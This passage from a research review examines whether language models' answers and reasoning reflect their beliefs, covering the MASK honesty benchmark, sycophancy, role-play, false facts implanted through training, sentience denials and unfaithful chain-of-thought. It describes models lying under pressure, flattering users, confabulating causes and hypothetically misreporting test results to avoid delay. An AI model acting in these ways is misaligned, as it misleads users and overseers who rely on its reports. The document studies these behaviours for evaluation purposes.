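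Calling these contradictions lies assumes that the models intended to mislead. The researchers built that intent into the situations and did not test for it separately. According to Scale Labs' *MASK* page, which ranks models on a private part of the benchmark, 15% to 25% of the prompts in most categories explicitly ask the model to take the false position, and about half of the disinformation prompts do. Some of the models may have been writing what they were asked to write, as a speechwriter does, without intending to mislead.

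Models that give false answers under pressure often seem to have had the true answer available. After GPT-4o had responded under pressure, Ren and colleagues asked it whether it had lied, in a way meant to take it out of its role. Its answer matched their verdict in 83.6% of the clear cases. Adding an instruction to be honest also raised the honesty scores of two small Llama 2 models by 12.2 and 8.8 points.

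Many newer models do much better. Scale Labs gives Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning a score of 95.3%. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports 95.4% for that model, 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. If Anthropic calculated the score the same way and a third of its responses fell into the "neither" group, Mythos Preview contradicted its belief in about 7% of the clear cases. But *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* describes tests of seven newer models, of which two were far more honest than the old trend predicted and most of the others were not.

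A high score shows that a model's statements under pressure match its answers in neutral conditions. But the neutral answers come from self-queries, so the benchmark cannot detect a model that misreports in both settings. If developers had trained a model to deny knowing how to pick a lock, it would deny this in both settings, and the benchmark would count the denial as honest.

### Agreeing with the user

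A user's opinion can also influence a model's answer. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model says what its user seems to want to hear, and in earlier tests, models changed their answers to suit different audiences. Developers now measure sycophancy before release. Anthropic, for example, reports that it was "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6.

Not every change of answer after a user disagrees is sycophantic, because the user may know something. Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 0.55, and users who comment on such claims are right 80% of the time. If a user says the claim is false, the model should lower its probability to

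(0.55 × 0.2) / (0.55 × 0.2 + 0.45 × 0.8) ≈ 0.23,

and answer "no". If it had started at 0.99, the same calculation gives 0.96, and it should still answer "yes". A switch on a claim the model was sure of is therefore much better evidence of sycophancy than a switch on a doubtful one.

Even then, the model might have changed its mind too easily instead of hiding what it thinks. One way to find out is to continue the conversation with a task that depends on the claim but doesn't mention it. If the model agrees with a user that a bridge is open but then plans a delivery that avoids it, its agreement was probably only verbal. If the route crosses the bridge, the model either has accepted the claim or is deferring to the user in its plans as well.

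For a self-query, the practical remedy is to leave out the user's opinion. If that is impossible, a researcher can ask the question twice in separate conversations, with the user expressing opposite opinions and giving no reasons. If the model agrees with the user both times, its answers provide little evidence about the claim.

### Speaking in character

A model playing Charles Darwin may say that light travels through the luminiferous aether, a substance that physicists of the time believed in and later abandoned. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested whether playing such a role changes what a model treats as true. The study used ten historical figures and five typical characters from past eras. For each, the researchers wrote 120 false claims that the person would probably have believed and 120 other false claims on similar topics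 that the person would have rejected. If a role made a model more accepting of falsehoods in general, its readings should rise for both groups.

The researchers put Llama 3.3 70B into character with a prompt, biographical examples, or training on 300 answers in the character's voice. They also used Open Character Training, a longer process that trains the model on a written account of the character's outlook and self-descriptions in character. For comparison, they included a model with emergent misalignment, a broad tendency towards harmful answers that appears after narrow training, in this case on bad medical advice.

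They then took three measurements. They used a truth probe, scaled so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, to measure how far training had moved the false claims. In the challenge test, they made the model assert a claim and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the reasoning test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim.

| Training | Change in probe reading | Claims defended | Claims used in reasoning |
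|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The rows are not perfectly comparable. The first two cover claims the character would have believed. In the last row, the probe figure covers only claims that deny historical atrocities or endorse people who committed them, while the other figures cover a wider range of false claims.

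After training on answers in character, the model defended 64.9% of the person's beliefs that are still considered true, compared with 14.2% of those that turned out to be false. The real person could not have told these groups apart. Unless people of the time held the true beliefs more firmly, the difference suggests that the model's modern knowledge affected how it played the role. It often withdrew a claim without leaving the character. The role still had some influence, since the model defended only 0.5% of the false claims that the person would have rejected.

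Open Character Training is a harder case. The model defended its claims about as often as the misaligned one did, but its probe readings moved less. On the dispositional view, it had moved much closer to believing them. A representationalist might be less sure, although Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may track how plausible a statement sounds instead of whether the model believes it. Judging from the published figures, the discarded beliefs already had readings of about 0.38 before the model was trained on answers in character, so the probe did not score them like ordinary falsehoods.

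If a role comes from the prompt, a researcher can remove it by asking about the claim in a new conversation without the role. This may not remove a role that the model learned in training, because the effects of training carry over to new conversations.

### Beliefs put there by training

Training might teach a model to answer "yes" to a false claim without affecting anything else it does. *Believe It or Not* tested this by implanting 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. In the most successful method, a language model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that took the false fact for granted. Llama was then trained on these documents mixed with ordinary web text.

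The researchers measured the depth of a belief in several ways. After implanting the claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, for example, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They told the model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles, asked it to look for errors in a text containing the claim, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns. They also used probes to compare the implanted facts with genuine knowledge. In a stricter test, they trained probes on a smaller Llama model with many implanted facts to detect any consistent difference between the false ones and true statements.

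| Kind of false fact | Example | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Held; the stricter probes missed all of them |
| Earlier events | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Held; the stricter probes missed three of five |
| Technical details | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held, but the stricter probes detected them |
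| Basic science and history | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often failed under scrutiny |

The success with recent events is least surprising, because the model had learned nothing that contradicted them and often found them plausible before training. The earlier events and technical details are better evidence that training can change a belief. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen3-32B, up to about 1,200 tokens of critical thinking did almost nothing to undo the change in its answers.

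The model with the false law of gravity used the law to solve physics problems, but called it wrong when asked to criticize a text that stated it. A self-query could therefore get either answer, depending on whether it prompted the model to apply the law or to look for a mistake. Detection by the stricter probes is weaker evidence of disbelief, because the synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than normal web text does, and the researchers suspect that the probes picked up traces of this.

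They also tried stating the false facts in the prompt, choosing the most convincing of 20 versions. The model then used the facts in its work, and ordinary truth probes classified most of them as true, but the model often gave them up when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes models trained to accept whatever facts appear in a marked part of the prompt. These models believed such facts more firmly than untrained models did, but still gave them up in longer arguments.

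These results make it hard to call an implanted "yes" insincere in most cases. When asked, the model would correctly report that it holds the belief, even though the belief is false. Its answer would not reveal where the belief came from or what the model would have answered before the training.

Training can also stop a model from giving answers it knows. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained models on about 340 short reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. The speaker felt incapable in one version of the reactions and capable in another. When the models had to choose an answer, both groups got about the same number of factual questions right. But when "I don't know" was an option, the "incapable" models chose it 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as the "capable" models on questions that both could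 answer. None of the training examples contained factual questions. A model that declines to say "yes" may therefore know that the claim is true but have learned not to commit itself.

### When a model says it is not sentient

Developers may have shaped what models say about whether they are sentient, which roughly means conscious and able to feel. Nobody can check these answers against the truth, but researchers can test whether they match the models' hidden states. Kaiser and Enderby (2026) did this for Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS models in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*. They asked the models questions such as "Is it true that you have subjective experiences?", along with versions about humans, versions about language models in general, and versions with "not" added.

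For 51 general questions, Qwen3-32B gave "yes" an average probability of 0.97 when the question was about humans and 0.12 when it was about the model itself. A truth classifier trained on the model's hidden states gave 0.98 and 0.07, so its readings agreed with the model's denials about itself.

This agreement would mean little if the classifier only predicted the model's next word. To prevent that, Kaiser and Enderby included training examples where the prompt told the model to always say "yes" or always say "no", but the labels stayed correct. When they told Qwen to say "yes" to the sentience questions, it did so almost every time, but the classifier's average score stayed below 0.25. Two other kinds of classifier largely failed this test. The score from one of them rose from about 0.15 to 0.79 when Qwen was told to say "yes".

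The researchers also looked at denials that were probably false. Qwen often said "no" when asked whether it knew about fraud or hacking, while the classifier gave a probability close to 1 that the answer was "yes". This is weaker evidence that the classifier can detect untruthful denials than it appears, because its training included 100 similar questions about drugs, weapons and violent crime, with "yes" as the correct answer whenever the question asked if the model had the knowledge. The classifier could have learned that models know about forbidden subjects without learning to recognize denials that conflict with a belief. If so, the test provides little evidence about whether it would recognize a false denial of sentience.

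A classifier trained on ordinary questions about animals, cities and general knowledge also gave a low reading, 0.06, for the model's own sentience, so the main result doesn't depend on the forbidden subjects. The simplest interpretation is that these models deny being sentient and represent the denial as true. Developers may still have shaped that answer. If training had changed only the model's words, a good classifier's reading should contradict them. But training can also change the representation, as it did for many of the implanted facts, and then the reading should match the denial without showing how the model came to represent it as true.

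When asked about senses other than sight, GPT-OSS-20B gave "yes" an average probability of 0.56, though it has no ears or skin. Its written reasoning suggests that models often took "you" to mean the person asking, so an answer that seems false about the model may be true of that person.

### Telling misreporting from other explanations

For a false answer to count as deliberate misreporting, the model must represent the claim as false and give the answer because of the effect it will have. A wrong "yes" alone is evidence of neither, and each of the other explanations makes a prediction that a researcher can test:

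| Explanation | What to look for |
|---|---|
| The model is unsure | Its answers vary even in neutral conditions |
| It misread the question | A clearer question changes the answer |
| It is agreeing with the user | The answer follows whichever opinion the user expresses |
| The context changed its belief | Other answers and decisions in that conversation change too |
| It is playing a role | The claim disappears when the role does, or gives way when challenged |
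| Training changed its belief | The claim persists in new conversations and guides unrelated tasks |
| It is misreporting deliberately | The answer depends on what the listener will do with it, while the model's own decisions rely on the truth |

The last row requires an experiment in which only the consequences change. Suppose an agent has to report whether a program passed its tests. The researcher keeps the test results and the wording of the question the same, but varies whether a failure would delay the agent's task. If the agent reports a pass only when a failure would delay its task, and meanwhile works on fixing the failed tests, confusion and uncertainty are poor explanations, and so is sycophancy if the listener expressed no preference.

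MASK offers some evidence of this kind, because the same model gives one answer in neutral conditions and another under pressure. Ren and colleagues also found that models that more strongly preferred honest outcomes in a separate set of choices lied less. That would be surprising if the contradictions were all due to confusion. But training a model to be honest could affect both its stated preferences and its answers under pressure, so the link does not show that the model considers honesty before each reply.

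A model that misreports consistently is much harder to catch, because it also gives the false answer when asked neutrally. Its decisions could still reveal that it believes something else, if they depend on the truth and the model does not recognize them as a test. Probes are less certain to catch it, because they have trouble with lies learned in training. If a model's answers, decisions and hidden states all indicate that it takes a false claim to be true, there is little reason to say that it secretly believes otherwise.

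For most premises, a model is unlikely to misreport its belief deliberately. A model asked in a fresh context whether metals conduct electricity has no user to please and no evident reason to mislead, so a wrong answer more likely comes from ignorance, the question's wording or a mistaken belief. The risk is greater for premises about the model's own work, such as "I checked every file", because a truthful answer may count against the model.

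## Did the answer depend on the premises that were checked?

A model may accept a premise under every wording, have no reason to misreport it, and still have reached its answer without it. Believing a premise and using it are different things, so there are four possible combinations:

| Does the model accept the premise? | Did the answer depend on it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A model follows a chain of links between made-up names. It writes down each link, and changing one changes its answer. |
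| Yes | No | A model that already knows the capital of France remarks that Paris lies on the Seine before answering. |
| No | No | GPT-4 answers that 10733 is not prime and then adds that it equals 3 × 3577. |
| No | Yes | ChatGPT plans a route using a flight from city E to city C, which it rejects when asked about it separately. |

In Zhang and colleagues' flight example, ChatGPT reasoned step by step before answering. It wrote that there were three flights from city E, although there were only two, and in the next step it chose the one that did not exist. This claim came early enough to affect the rest of the reasoning, unlike GPT-4's factorization, which came after its answer. The researchers did not test whether ChatGPT's final answer would have been different without the false claim.

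There is stronger evidence that text a model rejects can steer it. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on questions paired with reasoning about something else, such as a polynomial problem with reasoning about photosynthesis. When asked, the larger models almost always recognized that the reasoning addressed a different question. But when the researchers put the same text at the start of the model's own reasoning, accuracy fell sharply. They read 30 of the 70B model's failures, and in 28 the model had continued with the unrelated topic. The models rejected these texts as irrelevant, not as false, so the test differs somewhat from asking a model whether it believes its own claims.

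Entailer's answer depends on its premises by design, because it returns the answer with the highest-scoring proof. A reader can calculate by hand what a premise contributed, as in the suit of armor example. An ordinary written chain of thought doesn't guarantee this dependence. The model can answer from the question and what it learned in training without using the sentence it has just written, so researchers have to test whether it used that sentence.

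### Changing a step

The most direct test is to alter or delete a step and see whether the answer changes. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, designed problems where they could also predict the new answer. Each prompt listed facts linking made-up names, and the model had to follow two to six links, writing down each name it reached. When the researchers replaced one of the names the model had written, Qwen3-4B gave the answer that followed from the replacement 88.2% of the time.

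They then kept the text the same and replaced only the hidden states at that step with states from a run in which the step contained the other name. This produced the predicted answer in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% for replacements at a random position. They conclude that editing text overstates how much the answer depends on a step. Part of the difference from text editing may come from the replacement method, since replacing the hidden states of the original fact in the prompt worked in only 83% of cases. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B relied less on its written steps as problems got longer. The rate fell from 68% for problems with two links to 30% for those with six.

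Editing a premise tests whether the answer depends on the written sentence, but it can miss dependence on the belief that the sentence expresses. Suppose someone changes "Metals conduct electricity" to "Metals do not conduct electricity" and the answer stays the same. The premise may seem to have had no effect on the answer, but the model may have ignored the change because it believes that metals conduct. Results are easier to interpret when the premises use made-up names, because the model has no earlier beliefs about them.

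*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models often still answer correctly after researchers insert an error into the reasoning. This result is similarly ambiguous, because the model may have corrected the error or ignored the reasoning altogether. One variant of the experiment hides the original question, so the model has only the faulty reasoning to work from.

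An edit can also change the answer because the model copies a stated answer instead of working from the steps. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave Qwen2.5-3B worked solutions to 300 school mathematics problems and corrupted the last third of the steps. Accuracy fell by 76 percentage points when the solutions ended with a line stating the answer, but by only 4 points when Garcia removed that line. The model had mostly been copying the stated answer. Larger models were less prone to this, and Qwen2.5-32B followed a wrong final line after correct reasoning only about 1% of the time. Garcia also recommends checking whether the model can answer from the question alone. If it can, an answer that survives the corruption is weak evidence about whether the model used the reasoning.

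### Reading the answer early

Researchers can also test how early in the reasoning the answer is in place, either by cutting the reasoning short and forcing the model to answer or by training a probe to predict its eventual answer from the hidden states. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) did both with DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS 120B. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions. For comparison, a third model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the reasoning so far and reported which option, if any, the reasoning had reached by that point.

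On the easier questions, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final choice with high accuracy from the beginning, long before Gemini could find it in the text. On the harder ones, all three methods started low and improved at more similar rates. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model is already confident of its answer but continues to write as if it were working it out. They measured this by the difference between the rates at which the probe's accuracy and Gemini's accuracy changed as the reasoning went on:

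| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

A value near 0 means the written reasoning and the hidden states moved towards the answer together. This was true of R1 on the harder questions, but much less so of GPT-OSS.

In one of the easier questions, R1 had to choose the meaning of "New World Order" from four options. The probe gave one option a probability of over 90% before the reasoning began. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and it went through all the options three times, but the probe's reading did not change.

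A confident prediction from the probe doesn't prove that the model's answer is final. On a question about Python 3, the probe reached 90% for an answer that would have been right in Python 2. At step 38, R1 wrote about the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer. Someone who had stopped reading at 90% would have missed the step that changed the answer. Such cases seem to be uncommon on the easier questions, since stopping when the probe reached 95% saved 68% of R1's tokens and kept 97% of its original accuracy.

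In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) forced three smaller models to answer after every sentence of their reasoning. The models' confidence usually jumped at a single sentence and then stayed high. Gemma 4 26B reached this point after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. The researchers then altered 20% of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics. The model still gave the same answer in 61% of runs when the altered numbers came before the jump and in 95% when they came after it.

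Scalena and colleagues conclude that the later text has little or no influence. But when they altered half of the later numbers, the answer changed in 28% of runs. The later text may well have restated the answer, in which case these changes could be due to the copying that Garcia describes.

They also found that the choice of model mattered more than the difficulty of the task, which seems to conflict with *Reasoning Theater*. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because they left out every question the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and performative reasoning is probably most common on those questions.

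### Steps that leave the answer unchanged

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked at individual steps in nine open models and seven sets of problems. They estimated a model's commitment to the correct answer by converting its hidden states into next-token probabilities and reading off that answer's probability. They counted the model as committed if the probability was above 0.3. This classification matched whether the correct answer had appeared in the text on only 61.9% of steps. In 58.0% of the mismatches they flagged, the estimate hardly changed during the step. They call these steps "confabulated".

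They then examined 1,704 of these suspect steps from 314 cases. The committed answer did not change during any of them. This result follows partly from the selection, because they had chosen these steps for their negligible effect on the same estimate.

Their interventions are more informative. In 1,733 cases, they replaced a suspect step with text from a suspect step in another case. Final accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, indistinguishable from no effect. It fell by 2.1 points when they corrupted a random other step instead. So the suspect steps mattered less than others, but apparently most single steps could be lost without much harm.

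In another test, they cut the reasoning off at a suspect step and made the model answer. On a set of logical deduction problems, accuracy was 8.0 points higher than when they cut at a nearby step, but on MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond it was no different. The gain on logical deduction is hard to interpret because they always cut at the suspect step where the correct answer had the highest probability, and a forced answer there should do well.

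Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, call a step "decorative" if it has almost no causal effect on the answer. To measure the effect, they change the numbers in a step, make the model answer immediately, and record how much the probability of its original answer changes. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with altered numbers in those steps too. The score is

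score = (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps altered|) / 2.

Suppose that altering a step lowers the probability of the answer from 0.95 to 0.94 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.40 to 0.10 when they are not. The first effect is 0.01, because the model can reach the answer without the step. The second is 0.30, because the step can still lead the model to the answer when the earlier steps are wrong. The score is the average of the two effects, 0.155, which is far above the cut-off of 0.005 for a decorative step.

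Zhao and colleagues tested eleven models in the revised version of their work. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Decorative steps and steps that had an effect were mixed in the same chain.

These percentages probably include some steps that did matter. A calculation that only becomes useful five steps later may have no measurable effect yet, because the model has to answer straight after the altered step. Most of the decorative steps were indeed intermediate calculations. But removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps left most of Nemotron's accuracy intact, so many of those steps weren't needed when the rest of the chain was present.

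### Can an idle step still be a check?

An unchanged answer is poor evidence that a model didn't really check it. Someone who adds up a bill twice and gets the same total has still checked it. *First Try Matters* (2025) reports that over 90% of the reflections in eight reasoning models confirmed the previous answer, and that in most settings fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. These results could occur if the models carefully checked answers that were nearly always right, or if they checked nothing.

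A self-check matters only if it would have changed the answer had there been a mistake. Zhao and colleagues tested this by altering the numbers in earlier steps while leaving a correct self-check in place. Sometimes the model used the check and recovered the right answer, but in other cases the check had no effect and the answer was wrong. Steering the hidden states of these ineffective checks towards those of influential steps corrected the answer in at most about 51% of such cases.

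*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) looked at the checks that DeepSeek-R1 wrote after its first answer. The checks corrected only five failed answers, all by changing the format.

Other checks clearly affect the answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of a step by having the model finish the problem 50 times from just before it and 50 times from just after. In one geometry solution, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and its chance of reaching its final answer stayed the same. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, found a wrong sign, and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%. The two sentences look equally important in the text. Language models that judged the importance of steps from the text alone did better than random guessing, but fell far below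 the best score the measurements would allow.

A step can score zero on this measure even if the model used it. Du and colleagues give the example of a strong model evaluating a logical expression. The model may need to write down the value of one part, but if it always does so correctly, its chance of success is the same before and after that step.

There is also some evidence that expressions of doubt reflect real uncertainty. Boppana and colleagues counted how often R1 reconsidered, backtracked or had a sudden realization on the easier questions. These events were about twice as frequent per step in responses where the probe's confidence was not high from start to finish as in responses where it was (0.045 against 0.020). But they did not reliably coincide with changes in the probe's reading, so a particular "wait" could still be habit.

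For a check to work, what it detects must also affect the answer. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe that distinguished Qwen2.5-3B's right and wrong solutions with an AUC of 0.95, yet the model's stated confidence was almost as high for wrong solutions (4.55 out of 5) as for right ones (4.87). Accuracy hardly improved when they steered the model along the probe's direction or asked it to revise the solutions the probe flagged. They conclude that the signal the probe detects does not drive the reasoning. But they may have steered in the wrong direction, since the best direction for a probe is often a poor one for steering.

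### True premises, wrong explanation

A chain of reasoning can pass every self-query and still misdescribe how the model reached its answer. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 personal stories whose authors most readers considered to be in the wrong, and asked for its verdict on each. The model said the author was not in the wrong 37% of the time without a hint, and 95% of the time when the prompt hinted at that verdict. The reasoning also mattered less with the hint, when only 15% of responses contained a step that clearly changed the probability of the verdict, compared with 58% without it.

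Suppose such a response says that the author apologized and had been under stress. Both claims may be true, the model may accept both, and they may support the verdict. But if the hint determined the verdict, those claims are not why the model reached it. A self-query tests the claims in the chain, so it cannot detect a cause the chain leaves out.

Sometimes the chain of thought contains a made-up cause. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026), researchers asked a 7B model for a haiku about a quark while adding the concept "antibiotic" to its hidden states. The model wrote that the user had corrected the topic to antibiotics, then wrote a haiku about them. A self-query might help here, because the conversation shows that the user made no such correction. But the answer would be trustworthy only if the injection had stopped by then.

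### Combining a belief check with an intervention

Yang and colleagues came close to a combined test when they had models judge a text and then inserted the same text into the models' reasoning. A researcher could first ask a model, in a fresh context, about a premise it wrote itself, using both "Is it true?" and "Is it false?". The researcher could then replace that premise in the original reasoning with one that leads to a different answer, and see whether the model gives that answer.

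The belief check helps to interpret the result of editing a premise. If the answer stays the same and the model has no firm view of the premise, the answer probably didn't depend on it. If the answer stays the same but the model firmly believes the original premise, it may have used that premise despite the edit. The researcher would then have to change the belief itself, for example by steering the hidden states or training the model until its yes-score falls, and have the model solve the problem again from the start. If the answer changes while answers to unrelated questions do not, the original answer depended on the belief, whether or not it also depended on the written premise.

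The intervention shows which self-queries matter. If the model rejects a premise that determined the answer, that is a good reason to discard the answer and try again. If it rejects a premise that had no effect, deleting the premise will improve only the explanation. A premise that the model accepts and uses is the one most worth checking against an outside source, because an error there will probably carry through to the answer. If the model accepts a premise but did not use it, the premise may still be a good argument for the answer, but it should not be presented as the model's reason.

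Testing premises one at a time can miss premises the answer depends on. If either of two premises is enough to support the answer, changing only one will have no effect, so neither will seem to matter. Changing premises in pairs would reveal this, but a chain with ten premises has 45 pairs, and each pair needs several runs to separate a real effect from random variation.
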